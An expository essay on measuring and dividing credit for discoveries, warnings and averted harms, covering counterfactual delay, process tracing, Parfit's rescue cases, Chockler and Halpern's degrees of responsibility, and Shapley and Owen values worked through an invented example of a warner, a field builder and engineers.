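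Wentworth thinks it is more useful to ask how many years a discovery would have been delayed without the person who made it than to divide people neatly into leaders and followers. He wants someone to estimate this delay for a long list of discoveries and sort them by it. In a related post, *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, he notes that there are plenty of lists of discoveries that several people made independently, but apparently none of discoveries that nobody else was close to making. For all anyone knows, ten years is close to the most that any scientist has brought a discovery forward.

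The natural reply is that two discoverers don't show that many others were close behind. Perhaps only about five people alive in Newton's time could have invented calculus, since great work requires ability, ambition and a sense that there is something to find, which rarely come together. More than a year passed between Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace's announcement of natural selection and the publication of *On the Origin of Species*, and nobody else published a version of the theory in that time. This is weak evidence, because a scientist who has just read the answer has little reason to publish it again. Still, Leibniz shows only that the world could have done without Newton, not that it could have done without both. Wentworth's claim that somebody else would soon have followed rests on a guess, because there is no record of who those people might have been.

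The reply therefore does little to raise Newton's but-for credit, which stays small as long as Leibniz is there. It does suggest that the two together may have brought calculus forward by a long time. Some people would add that Newton deserves admiration for doing something so difficult, whoever else was about to do it, but that is a claim about praise and doesn't require an estimate of the delay. Disputes over which of the two was first don't settle how long the delay would have been.

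Wentworth expects politics to resemble science. Many countries abolished slavery around the same time with little coordination, which suggests to him that particular campaigners were not decisive. I find this less convincing than the case of calculus, because a method published once can be used everywhere, while each country needed its own campaigners to change its laws.

### Evaluating advocacy without a control group

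Evaluators of a campaign for a law usually have only one legislature and one vote to study, so they can't make the kind of comparison a clinic makes between treated and untreated patients. They look instead for evidence within the case.

In *process tracing*, an evaluator writes down rival explanations of a decision, works out what evidence each would have left, and looks for it. In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four tests, which differ in how likely the evidence is if the explanation is true and how likely it is if the explanation is false. Suppose a regulator bans a chemical after F's warning, and an evaluator initially sees a 30% chance that the warning caused the ban. The table uses invented probabilities to show how each test would change that estimate.

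| Test | Evidence the evaluator looks for | Chance of finding it if the warning caused the ban | Chance if it did not | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Newspapers wrote more about the chemical after the warning | 60% | 40% | 39% | 22% |
| Hoop | Officials had read the warning before they drafted the ban | 95% | 50% | 45% | 4% |
| Smoking gun | A memo gives the warning as the reason for starting the draft | 40% | 2% | 90% | 21% |
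| Doubly decisive | A full record of the deliberations shows that the warning settled the matter | 95% | 2% | 95% | 2% |

An explanation that fails a hoop test is ruled out, but many false explanations pass. Smoking-gun evidence strongly supports an explanation, but its absence means little because officials often don't write down their reasons. Doubly decisive evidence, which confirms one explanation and rules out the others, is rare.

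Even if the evaluator were 95% sure that F's warning caused the ban, calculating her but-for credit would still require an estimate of when someone else would have warned the regulator if she had said nothing. If a warning that caused the ban would earn 34 units by the speed-up calculation, and the evaluator is 90% sure that F's did, her expected credit is about 31 units.

*Contribution analysis*, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed around 2000, suits longer chains of events. For the field builder B, an evaluator might start with the theory that B's courses trained people, that those people joined the engineers, and that the engineers finished sooner as a result. The evaluator gathers evidence for each link, considers other explanations, such as the engineers' own recruiting, and writes a provisional account. After asking sceptics where the account is weakest, the evaluator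 collects more evidence there and revises it. This produces a reasoned judgement about whether B helped, but not an estimate of how many units of harm B averted. Estimating that would require finding out how many of the trainees would have entered the field anyway.

Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, writing in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, doubt that anyone can measure the effect of a particular advocacy project with much confidence. They compare two American campaigns. Advocates of health care reform spent decades and hundreds of millions of dollars, and Congress passed a law in 2010. Advocates of cap and trade, a system of tradable permits for carbon emissions, ran a similar campaign for more than a decade with support from large businesses and a former vice president, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck.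 An evaluator who studied only the health campaign would probably have credited its tactics.

Tactics that worked once may also not work again, because opponents adapt. Flooding Congress with phone calls was effective until everyone did it. Successes also have many contributors, and some of the benefits an organisation produces appear in other organisations' results. A magazine that trains young writers and then loses them to larger publications may look unproductive if an evaluator counts only its own articles. This is a particular problem for field builders, whose best work is often training people who go on to work elsewhere.

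Teles and Schmitt therefore advise funders to spread their funding, judge the whole portfolio over many years, and assess how well organisations adapt instead of scoring individual campaigns. This is sensible advice for choosing future grants, but it largely gives up on dividing the credit for past results. David Devlin-Foltz of the Aspen Institute replied in SSIR that evaluators can rarely establish precisely who made a change happen, though they can help advocates learn and improve. *Advocacy Evaluation* (2012) recommends working closely with a campaign's staff and using data to adjust the campaign as it runs. An evaluator who does this may improve the campaign but will find it harder to judge from the outside what would have happened without it.

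### Why warnings are harder to assess than devices

It is easier to estimate what would have happened without a particular engineer than without a particular person who gave a warning. Engineers can test a rival's prototype against the device and measure how much worse it is, and patents and laboratory records show roughly when the rival would have finished. There is no similar record of people who were about to give a warning. Some of them would have dropped the idea once someone else spoke, and others would have joined that person's campaign and would now look like followers.

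A warning also works only if people listen, and the same words from someone else might have had a different effect. Merton noted that scientists often publish a finding that nobody notices until somebody else rediscovers it. Because repetition makes a finding more likely to be heard, he rejected the idea that all but one of several co-discoverers are superfluous. So an evaluator who finds a warning that predates F's can't conclude that F was replaceable. The earlier warner may have lacked the standing, evidence or timing to persuade anyone. But F may also have succeeded only because earlier warnings had prepared her audience.

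Warnings also reduce risk through other people's work, which may be delayed by something else. Suppose F gives her warning in year 0 and a substitute would have given it in year 5. The engineers need six years after a warning to build the remedy, but they also need a material that nobody can make until year 8. The remedy therefore arrives in year 8, when it would have arrived in year 11 without her. She brought the warning forward by five years but the remedy by only three, so at 4 units a year her credit is 12, not 20. If the material had become available only in year 11, her warning would not have brought the remedy forward at all.

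Finally, visible harm can act as a warning. If people would have noticed the damage and built the same remedy by year 15 even if nobody had predicted it, the horizon for F's credit is 15 years instead of 40, and the 34 units in the speed-up example shrink to 24. This limit doesn't apply to a disaster that gives no visible sign before it strikes. In that case, the estimate of F's credit depends heavily on *p*, the number that is hardest to find evidence for.

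## Giving credit by but-for difference

The simplest rule for assigning credit gives each contributor the whole difference that his or her presence made. Let *N* be everyone who contributed, and let *v*(*S*) be the coalition value of a group *S*. If nobody would have stepped in for an absent contributor *i*, then

but-for credit of *i* = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*).

### The totals for F, B and E

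In the invented case, the warner F, the field builder B and the engineers E together avert 90 units of harm, and if any of them is missing, no one else does their work.

| Who is missing | Harm the others avert | But-for credit of the missing contributor |
|---|---|---|
| F | 20 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 50 |
| E | 0 | 90 |
| Total | | 210 |

The credits add up to 210 for an achievement of 90, an example of Sempere's warning that but-for credits can exceed the total value. The extra 120 comes from counting some units more than once. The 10 units that E averts alone count once, the 40 that require E and one other contributor count twice, and the 40 that require all three count three times, which makes 10 + 80 + 120 = 210.

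When contributors can replace each other, the rule gives too little credit instead of too much. Suppose two equally good engineering teams built the same remedy at the same time. If either team had been absent, the world would still have averted 90 units, so each team's but-for credit is zero, while F still gets 70 and B still gets 50. If F and B had perfect doubles too, every credit would be zero. Undercounting in one place can cancel overcounting in another, so a total close to 90 doesn't show that the credits are fair.

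Charities run into this problem when they report their results. *Triple counting impact in EA* (Joey, 2018) describes someone who gives $1,000 after dealing with four organisations in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others. If each organisation spent $500 to win this donor and takes full credit, each can report raising $2 for every dollar it spent, although together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000. A commenter from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours replied that such cases are fairly uncommon, because someone else would often have done something similar. 80,000 Hours rarely claims more than 30% of the impact of a career change, and it usually assumes it brought the change forward by between six months and four years. These discounts keep the totals down when substitutes exist, but F, B and E have none.

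A contributor's credit can depend heavily on how other people respond. In an example from the online essay *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, the Against Malaria Foundation commits $1 million to a distribution of bed nets. If that commitment leads the Gates Foundation to add $400,000, the charity's but-for credit is $1.4 million worth of nets. If instead the British aid department would have given $500,000 had the charity stayed out, the credit is only $500,000 worth. An evaluator who removes the charity but leaves everyone else's behaviour unchanged will wrongly get $1 million in both cases. A full account of the charity's impact would also include what the other funder did, or would have done, with its money elsewhere.

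### Parfit's rescue missions

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic argument for judging one's own acts by but-for difference. He imagines that rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and that raising the lift takes the weight of four people on a platform. A rescuer can join three others there or go elsewhere and save ten people alone. If she goes elsewhere, a fifth person will take her place.

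Suppose all five rescuers go to the platform. An equal share of the hundred lives is twenty each, so a rescuer who wants the largest share will join the others rather than save the ten. But the other four would have saved the miners without her, and the ten die because she joined them. Her but-for credit for joining is zero, so if she chooses by but-for credit, she will correctly save the ten instead.

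In the second mission there is no fifth person, so the hundred will die unless all four come. The rescuer could instead save fifty others alone. Her equal share at the platform is now twenty-five, so if she chose by shares, she would leave to save the fifty and the hundred would die. Her but-for credit for joining is a hundred, so choosing by that measure would again lead her to the right choice, which is to join.

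Parfit reaches this answer by revising the idea of a share twice. The rescuer should subtract from her own share whatever her joining takes from other people's shares, and add whatever it gives to them. In the first mission, her joining lowers four other people's shares by five lives each, which leaves her with 20 − 20 = 0. In the second, it raises three other people's shares from zero to twenty-five each, which gives her 25 + 75 = 100. The revised view no longer divides the hundred miners among the four rescuers, since each rescuer counts as saving all of them. Parfit sees no objection in this, because each of them does save a hundred people with the help of the others.

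Suppose F faces the same choice and could avert 40 units of some unrelated harm instead of giving her warning. If she counts her credit as an equal share of the 90 units, which is 30, she will take the other project. The engineers and the field builder will then avert 20 units and she will avert 40, for a total 30 units lower than if she had given the warning. If she counts her but-for credit of 70 instead, she will give the warning.

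Each of the three credits is correct, but their total of 210 is absurd and has no valid use. According to *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, the mistake is in adding them. F's credit compares the actual world with one that lacks only F, while E's credit compares it with one that lacks only E, where F still gives her warning. Adding the two would make sense only if a single world could lack F and still contain her warning. To find what the three achieved together, we have to remove all of them at once, which gives a difference of 90. The right number for F to use when she decides what to do is still 70.

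A prize committee might try to fix the rule by scaling the credits down to fit the total, but this fails if a second engineering team duplicates the first. With one team, F, B and E would get 30, about 21 and about 39 units. Adding the second team gives F 52.5 units, B 37.5 and the engineers nothing, although there would have been no remedy without engineers.

Parfit accepts some odd consequences of his view. If someone else would certainly have saved a drowning man, whoever pulls him out has not, on this view, benefited him, and should have used the time to save another person's arm. That is good advice for a rescuer deciding what to do, but it would be strange to write in a history of the rescue that the rescuer did not benefit the man.

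Parfit deals with redundancy by looking at what people do together. In his third mission, five people stand on the platform when four would have been enough. None of the five makes a difference individually, but together they save the miners. Similarly, each of the two engineering teams gets zero, but the pair gets 90. The group has to exclude bystanders, since the remedy would also not exist if both teams and a bystander had all acted differently. Parfit therefore credits the smallest group whose members could together have changed the outcome. He points out that this definition doesn't pick out a single group in the third mission. The lift would have stayed down if any two of the five had stayed away, so there are ten equally small groups. Even when there is only one such group, its members still need a way to divide the credit.

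### When the next donation is unlike the last

A donor who wants to choose by but-for difference needs to forecast what the next dollar will do. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, argue that charity evaluators make this forecast badly. An evaluator divides a programme's past benefits by its costs, or compares the latest change in each, and assumes that the next dollar will do about as much good. They call this method "myopic marginalism". It works well for bed nets, since one more net does roughly as much good as the one before, but fails when the benefits are *lumpy*, arriving all at once after enough people have contributed.

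In their simplest example, a farmer needs two people to lift a rock. If she hires one worker, sees that the rock hasn't moved and concludes that workers are useless, she will never hire the second. Their more serious example is footbinding in China, which lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. Families that abandon such a custom early mostly suffer for it, because their daughters become harder to marry. The family that makes the minority large enough ends the practice. A charity that persuades families one at a time would look useless, or even harmful, until just before it succeeded.

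The benefits of field building often come in jumps too. Suppose a remedy worth 90 units needs twenty trained engineers, and B has trained nineteen. Her courses have produced no benefit so far. Training the twentieth engineer will add 90 units, and training a twenty-first will add nothing. The average over twenty trainees is 4.5 units, but no single trainee adds that amount.

One reply is that a donor who doesn't know where the tipping point is can still multiply the possible benefit by the chance of being decisive. Parfit reasons this way about voting, where a vote can be worth casting even though it will almost certainly change nothing. If a voter has a one in a hundred million chance of deciding an American presidential election, and the result affects two hundred million people, the expected benefit of the vote is twice what the average person gains if the better candidate wins.

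The same reasoning works for B. Suppose the number of engineers needed is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100. Before she starts, each of the hundred possible trainees has a 1% chance of being the decisive one and an expected value of 0.9 units, which equals the average return. After nineteen trainees and no remedy, the chance that the next one is decisive has risen to 1 in 81, and the expected value to 1.1 units. B therefore has slightly more reason to train another engineer than she did at the start, although a myopic marginalist would have closed the course by then.

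But that calculation assumed that the tipping point was equally likely to be anywhere, and not knowing where it is does not make that true. Côté and Steuwer say that a donor often knows only that it lies somewhere between one person and everybody, which is too little for an estimate. Lessons from other campaigns may not carry over either. Nobody could have learned from other countries how many families had to abandon footbinding, because only China practised it. Their criticism is right about the forecast, since a donor can't tell from past returns which donation will be decisive. But it does not undermine the but-for rule, because the decisive donation still makes all the difference.

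Côté and Steuwer also consider the reply that bed nets have at least proved their worth. They answer that a test that can't detect lumpy benefits doesn't help compare bed nets with a campaign against child marriage. They think a donor may reasonably prefer known odds to unknown ones but isn't rationally required to, and that if every donor were this cautious, causes such as liberty would always lose out. They conclude that donors may choose either kind of charity, and that signs such as clear goals and a record of meeting them can help rule out the bad ones. The only commenter on *[Linkpost] Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, a forum post about the paper, objects that effective altruists already endorse plenty of work for its lumpy benefits. This may well be true of the movement as a whole, but Côté and Steuwer were writing about how it evaluates global poverty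 charities.

### Degrees of responsibility

An evaluator at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, commented under Joey's post that it had once asked organisations how much credit they should take for a change in policy, and got answers like "40%". He could not work out what that meant, and found it more useful to ask when the change would have happened without them. In a case he gave, a hundred organisations campaign for a law when any fifty would have been enough. The law would have passed just as soon if any one of them had stayed out, so the answer doesn't help a historian divide the credit.

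Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) offers a graded alternative for cases like this. A contributor's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the contributor decisive. If no set of changes would, the degree is zero. In the election described earlier, this measure gives each voter 1/6 in the 11–0 vote, where *k* is 5, and each voter in the majority 1 in the 6–5 vote, where *k* is 0.

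In the campaign for the law, fifty other organisations would have to drop out before any one became decisive, so each scores 1/51. The two engineering teams that built the same remedy score 1/2 each. Both results are more sensible than zero. Low scores can even be good news, because they mean the outcome did not depend on one contributor. Chockler and Halpern point out that engineers can use the measure to test a system's fault tolerance by checking that no component scores highly. A field with several independent warners is safer than a field with one, although each warner scores less.

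The measure grades responsibility for something that either happens or doesn't, such as the passing of a law. When the outcome is an amount, the grades depend on the threshold we choose, and the ranking of F, B and E is different for almost every threshold.

| Outcome | F | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 units averted | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| At least 20 units averted | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| At least 40 units averted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
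| All 90 units averted | 1 | 1 | 1 |

B scores 1/2 for the second outcome because she would have been decisive if F had been absent. She scores nothing for the third because E and F reach 40 units without her, and E and B would not reach 40 without F. For the actual outcome of 90 units, all three score 1, so the measure does not separate them. It handles redundant contributors better than complementary ones.

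Chockler and Halpern can also distinguish a winner from a runner-up, which the but-for rule can't do. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. Neither throw made a difference to whether the bottle broke, but only Suzy broke it. If the model records whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's responsibility is zero. Suzy's is 1 if we may imagine that Billy throws and misses, and 1/2 if we may only imagine that he doesn't throw. An engineering team that finishes a week before its rival is in Suzy's position. Its score depends on whether we can reasonably imagine the rival's remedy failing, as we plainly can for a new vaccine before its trials.

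Chockler and Halpern assume that the evaluator knows exactly how the outcome depends on what each person does. When actions only change the odds, the responsibility assigned to each person can be different. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, consider two self-driving cars that crash at a snowy junction because neither brakes. With perfect brakes, either car could have prevented the crash by braking, so each would have a responsibility of 1. But the first car's brakes would have failed to stop it 20% of the time, and the second's 60% of the time. Using Shapley values, Mu and Najib give the first car a responsibility of 0.64 and the second 0.24. The first car gets more because it could have done more to prevent the crash. The two figures add up to 0.88 because there was a 12% chance of a crash even if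 both cars had braked. Their formula is for harms, and they conjecture that a version for good outcomes would have the same properties. If so, a warner whom officials were likely to believe would get more credit than one they would probably have ignored, even if the remedy needed both.

### Foresight and luck

A person can be fully responsible for averting a disaster even if they were only guessing. Chockler and Halpern's *degree of blame*, the measure used in the firing squad example earlier, helps to separate foresight from luck. It is the average of a person's responsibility across the situations that seemed possible beforehand, weighted by probability. We can use the same average to judge how much credit a warner deserved on the evidence available at the time.

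Suppose F's measurements support a 60% chance that a chemical is dangerous. Her warning will be decisive if it is, and otherwise there is no harm to avert, so her expected responsibility is 0.6. L warns that a different chemical is certain to kill people, although the evidence supports only a 2% chance. Both chemicals turn out to be dangerous, and both warnings lead to a ban. Each woman has a responsibility of 1 for what her warning prevented, but L's expected responsibility was 0.02. If F's chemical had turned out to be harmless, her responsibility would have been zero, but her expected responsibility would still have been 0.6.

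Expected responsibility also falls when others might speak up. If F thought there was an even chance that another chemist would give the same warning at the same time, she would have a responsibility of 1/2 in those cases. Her average would drop from 0.6 to 0.45.

The result depends on which beliefs supply the probabilities. L was certain, so she would score 1 and beat F if we used her own. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor whose patient dies because a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is zero if we judge him by what he knew, but a lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and that he should have checked. Legal theorists have considered what a person believed, should have believed, and believes afterwards. What the warner should have believed is the best choice for judging a warning, since using actual beliefs rewards overconfidence.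 Using beliefs formed afterwards is worse still, because F and L look equally wise once everybody knows that both chemicals were dangerous.

A record of past warnings can help show whether someone was right by luck. If L issues fifty unrelated warnings, each with a 2% chance of being right, there is a 64% chance that at least one will come true. Anyone who remembers only that one will think she is good at predicting. If F issued fifty warnings as well founded as her first, about thirty would come true. But most people who give an important warning give only one or two, so an evaluator usually has to judge the reasons they gave at the time.

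A warning can be sensible even when the harm it describes is unlikely. Parfit points out that a nuclear engineer should not ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. A 2% chance of averting 10,000 units of harm averts 200 units in expectation, while F's 60% chance of averting 90 units averts 54. If L had said there was a 2% chance of a catastrophe and someone ought to check, her warning would have been as well founded as F's, and possibly more important.

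## Dividing credit with the Shapley value

The but-for credits of F, B and E add up to 210 for an achievement of 90. The Shapley value credits each of them with the average of what they add across all the orders in which the three could have joined, so the total is 90.

### The six orders of F, B and E

Three people can join in six orders. If F joins first, then E, then B, F adds nothing, because a warning alone averts no harm. E then raises the total from 0 to 40 units, and B raises it from 40 to 90.

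| Order of joining | F adds | B adds | E adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, B, E | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| F, E, B | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| B, F, E | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| B, E, F | 70 | 0 | 20 |
| E, F, B | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| E, B, F | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| Average | 28.3 | 18.3 | 43.3 |

Every row adds up to 90, so the averages do too, apart from rounding. Each contributor joins last in two of the six orders, and the amount they add then is their but-for credit. F's share is therefore a third of her but-for credit of 70, plus a sixth of the 30 units she adds when only E has joined before her.

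Ten contributors can join in more than 3.6 million orders, but a formula makes it unnecessary to list them. Let *n* be the number of contributors, and let *s* be the number of people in a group *S* that does not include contributor *i*. Then

Shapley value of *i* = sum over all such *S* of [*s*!(*n* − *s* − 1)!/*n*!] × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which the members of *S*, and nobody else, join before *i*. The second is what *i* adds to *S*. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, the number of ways to order three people.

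### The four axioms

Shapley proved in 1953 that his formula is the only one that satisfies a short list of axioms. The usual modern list has four. *Efficiency* requires the shares to add up to the whole achievement. *Symmetry* requires equal shares for two contributors who add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them. The *null player* axiom requires a share of zero for someone who adds nothing to any group. *Additivity* applies when the same people achieve two things. If a treaty prevents skin cancer and slows global warming, dividing the credit for each benefit separately and adding up each person's shares must give the same result as dividing the credit for the combined benefit.

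The invented case shows why these axioms determine the shares. Of the 90 units, 10 require only E, another 10 require E and B, 30 require E and F, and 40 require all three. Each of these amounts can be treated as a separate achievement. B is a null player in the 30 units, and E and F are symmetrical, so E and F get 15 each. By the same reasoning, E and B get 5 each of the 10 units that require both, and each of the three gets 13.3 of the 40. By additivity, E's total is 10 + 5 + 15 + 13.3 = 43.3. Game theorists call the separate amounts Harsanyi dividends. In *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, He, Shan and Zhou (2025) write the Shapley value as an equal division of each dividend among the people it requires.

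The Shapley value gives Lewontin's mortar mixer and bricklayer half the credit each, because neither can build any of the wall without the other. The shares depend only on what each man could build alone and what they can build together, not on how much work each did. Someone who thinks the bricklayer deserves more because he worked longer needs a different rule.

Additivity is the axiom that gives F more than B. Without it, an evaluator could give 30 units each to F, B and E, since an equal split among everyone who isn't a null player satisfies the other three axioms. A more intuitive condition, *strong monotonicity*, leads to the same result. It requires that if someone adds at least as much to every group in one situation as in another, his or her share must be at least as large in the first. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) uses a 1985 proof that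 the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. If the engineers improve their remedy so that it averts 30 more units whoever else takes part, B still adds what she added before, so her Shapley share stays at 18.3 and the engineers get all 30 extra units. An equal split would raise B's share from 30 to 40 for an improvement that had nothing to do with her.

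A critic can also reject efficiency. Friedenberg and Halpern discuss the philosopher Cooper, who argued in 1968 that a group's responsibility can't always be divided among its members, just as nobody can say how much of a stew's flavour came from each ingredient. Lewontin's view is similar. A historian can accept this argument and leave the 40 joint units undivided, but a committee that has to pay out a fixed sum must divide them.

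### Sempere's case for the Shapley value

In 2019 Sempere argued that effective altruists should assign impact using Shapley values instead of but-for credit. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can fund a joint project that needs both donations and does 15 units of good, or two separate projects that do 10 units each. Each donor gets but-for credit of 15 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so if both want the most credit, they will choose the joint project and do less good. Their Shapley shares are 7.5 and 10, so donors who maximise those will choose the separate projects. Sempere claims more generally that people who maximise their Shapley credit maximise the total good.

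His other examples concern undercounting. Newton and Leibniz each get half the Shapley credit for calculus, though neither gets any but-for credit. If ten people each publish a copy of a dangerous AI model and the first copy does all the damage, none of them makes a difference alone, but the Shapley value assigns each a tenth of the damage.

As with the vaccination clinics and the reminders, the Shapley value is the same whoever gave first, so Alice gains nothing by waiting for Bob. Sempere calls this property "order indifference" and equates it with linearity, which is additivity plus the requirement that doubling every coalition value doubles every share, but the two properties are different. A coalition value depends on who took part, not on when, so any rule based only on coalition values has order indifference, including the but-for rule and an equal split. Efficiency, symmetry, order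 indifference and the null player axiom don't single out the Shapley value, because giving F, B and E 30 units each also satisfies all four.

Sempere is also wrong to say that the null player axiom follows from the other three. Even with additivity on the list, it doesn't follow, because an equal split among everybody, including bystanders, satisfies efficiency, symmetry and additivity. The mistake may come from Shapley's original list, which had only three axioms because the first combined efficiency with the null player condition (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Shapley value*). Neither mistake affects the examples above, which Sempere worked out correctly.

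### Contributors who can replace each other

Suppose the engineers are necessary and any one of *n* warners would have been enough. The engineers complete the achievement unless they join first, which happens in one of every *n* + 1 orders, so their share is *n*/(*n* + 1). A particular warner completes it only if the engineers join first and she joins second, so her share is 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)).

| Number of warners | Engineers | Each warner | All warners together |
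|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 75% | 8.3% | 25% |
| 7 | 87.5% | 1.8% | 12.5% |

Sempere applies the same idea to hiring. An organisation has a job worth 100 units of impact and seven qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. He gives the organisation 85.71 units and each applicant 2.38, but the eight shares add up to more than 102, which breaks the efficiency axiom. The organisation should get 87.5 and each applicant about 1.79. His figures are right for six applicants, so he probably counted the organisation as one of the seven. His results for two and three applicants agree with the formula.

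Six of the seven applicants never do the job, yet each gets as much credit as the one who does. The same thing can happen with warners. Suppose F gave the warning, and a second chemist, G, would have given it if F had not. For simplicity, this example leaves out B, and F and the engineers together avert 90 units. An evaluator who ignores G will give F 45 units. One who lists G as a contributor will give 15 units each to F and G and 60 to the engineers. One who leaves G off the list but assumes she would have stepped in will give F nothing, because the engineers would avert 90 units with or without F.

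If both women gave the warning, G belongs on the list. If G stayed silent, it seems wrong to credit her for a warning she would have given but didn't, and her readiness to speak should count in the estimate of what the engineers would have achieved without F. That estimate should allow for delay. If G would have spoken five years later, and the delay would have reduced the amount averted by 20 units, the engineers would have averted 70 without F. F's Shapley share is 10, half of her speed-up credit of 20. The engineers get the other half because the earlier warning would have averted nothing without them.

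Coalition values also make it hard to distinguish a winner from a runner-up. If two engineering teams finish the same remedy a week apart, each can replace the other almost perfectly, so they get almost equal shares. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, accept this consequence. They hold Suzy and Billy equally responsible for the broken bottle, although only Suzy's rock hit it, and compare the two with assassins who fire at the same person at the same moment. Most people would blame both assassins, whichever bullet arrived first. The comparison works less well for credit, since people often want to know who made the vaccine they received.

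### Deciding who counts as one contributor

Shapley shares depend on whether an evaluator counts engineering as one contributor or several. Suppose one warner, one field builder and eight engineering teams were all necessary. Each gets a tenth of the credit, so engineering as a whole gets 80%. If the eight teams worked for a single company, and the evaluator counted that company as one contributor, engineering would get a third.

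The effect is smaller when the engineers can achieve something alone, but it doesn't disappear. If E consists of two teams and neither can build anything without the other, engineering's total rises from 43.3 units to 56.7, while F's share falls from 28.3 to 20 and B's from 18.3 to 13.3. Sempere found the same effect in his vaccination example. An Indian state vaccinates 30% of its 10 million people, and a charity's reminders raise this to 35%. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one contributor, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary. The charity spent $100,000, so its cost per credited vaccination rises from $0.40 to $2.20.

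The *Owen value*, introduced by Owen in 1977, limits this effect by dividing the credit in two steps, as *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) explains. An evaluator first divides the total among groups, treating each group as one player, and then divides each group's amount among its members. The result is the same as averaging only over orders in which each group's members join consecutively. With one warner, one field builder and eight necessary engineering teams, grouping by stage gives each stage a third of the credit and each engineering team an eighth of that third, or about 4%.

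Owen kept efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom but replaced symmetry with two conditions. Interchangeable members of the same group must get equal shares, and interchangeable groups must get equal totals. He and colleagues show that a weaker condition on groups, together with one further axiom, can replace the second of these. The weaker condition requires equal totals only when every member of one group is useless without every member of the other, as manufacturers and sellers might be in some industries. The warner, the field builder and the eight teams fit this description, so the equal split among stages doesn't depend on Owen's stronger condition.

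But someone has to decide what the groups are, and that choice can change the shares. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, using markets where companies sell whole datasets for training machine learning models. If each company counts as one contributor, a company can divide its data among subsidiaries and collect more in total for the same data. They call this a "shell company attack" and prove that it increases the company's total on average under a condition that often holds when a model's performance levels off as more data comes in. In their experiment, one company's valuation fell as another split its holdings into more and more parts, even though the first company's data stayed the same.

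They solve this by calculating a Shapley value for every data point and adding up the values of the points each company owns. Given their other axioms, this is the only rule under which nobody's total depends on how other people divide themselves. The method works because a dataset comes in natural units. People are the nearest equivalent in engineering, and counting people favours large teams. If each of the eight teams had 50 members and all of them were necessary, F would get 1/402 of the credit and engineering would get 99.5%.

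The Owen value avoids rewarding large teams but can be manipulated through the choice of stages. If testing and manufacturing count as separate stages, engineering's share rises from a third to a half. In other cases, merging increases the share. The seven applicants in the hiring example get 12.5 units in total if they bargain separately, but a union of all seven would get 50. An evaluator can limit this manipulation by fixing the groups before anyone calculates the shares. The evaluator still has to judge which kinds of work deserve a share of their own, because neither rule determines that.

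### When one contribution must come first

In three of the six orders, B joins before F has named the danger. In 1992 Faigle and Kern proposed excluding such orders with precedence constraints.

| Orders that count | F | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 28.3 | 18.3 | 43.3 |
| F before B | 10 | 33.3 | 46.7 |
| F before both B and E | 0 | 25 | 65 |
| Only F, B, E | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Only E, B, F | 70 | 10 | 10 |

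When only one order counts, each contributor gets credit for what they add to the work of those who came before. Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026) prove this in *SPRM* for the steps in a language model's reasoning, which also come in a fixed order. They decided not to assign credit this way, partly because it requires an accurate estimate of the value after every step.

Requiring F to come before B cuts F's share from 28.3 to 10 and nearly doubles B's, even though it means that B depends on her. All of F's credit comes from the three orders in which she joins after the engineers, because if she joins before them, there is no remedy for her warning to improve.

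The joining orders are therefore best understood as a method of accounting, not as the order in which people acted. When F is placed last, the evaluator counts the other two first and then asks how much her warning, given when she gave it, adds to the total. *The extended Shapley value for generalized cooperative games under precedence constraints* develops a version for cases where a group's achievement does depend on the order in which its members joined. If the orders were read that way here, and a warning that came after the engineering was worthless, F would get no credit, because in every order she would be either too early to have an effect or too late.

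Precedence constraints make more sense for originals and copies. Suppose G merely repeated F's warning, and either woman's warning alone would have let the engineers avert 90 units. Without a constraint, F and G get 15 units each. If F must come before G, F gets 30 and G gets nothing. Lee and colleagues, the four researchers who described the shell company attack, used precedence constraints for a similar purpose in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*. In their tests on datasets that included copies, the ordinary Shapley value gave a provider of copied data too much credit, while precedence constraints preserved more of the credit for the original sources.

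F gets more credit if the others' dependence on her is modelled with a *permission structure*, in which some people can't act unless others take part. *The Shapley Value and Games with Hierarchies* (Algaba and van den Brink, 2019) compares these structures with precedence constraints. If B and E both need F, then E alone averts 0 units instead of 10, and E and B together avert 0 instead of 20. The ordinary Shapley value of this revised table gives F 36.7 units, B 16.7 and E 36.7, whereas treating "F had to come first" as a precedence constraint gives F nothing. The permission structure's result is more sensible for a warning. If the engineers could have done nothing without F, the coalition values should show it, and excluding some of the orders doesn't correct those values.

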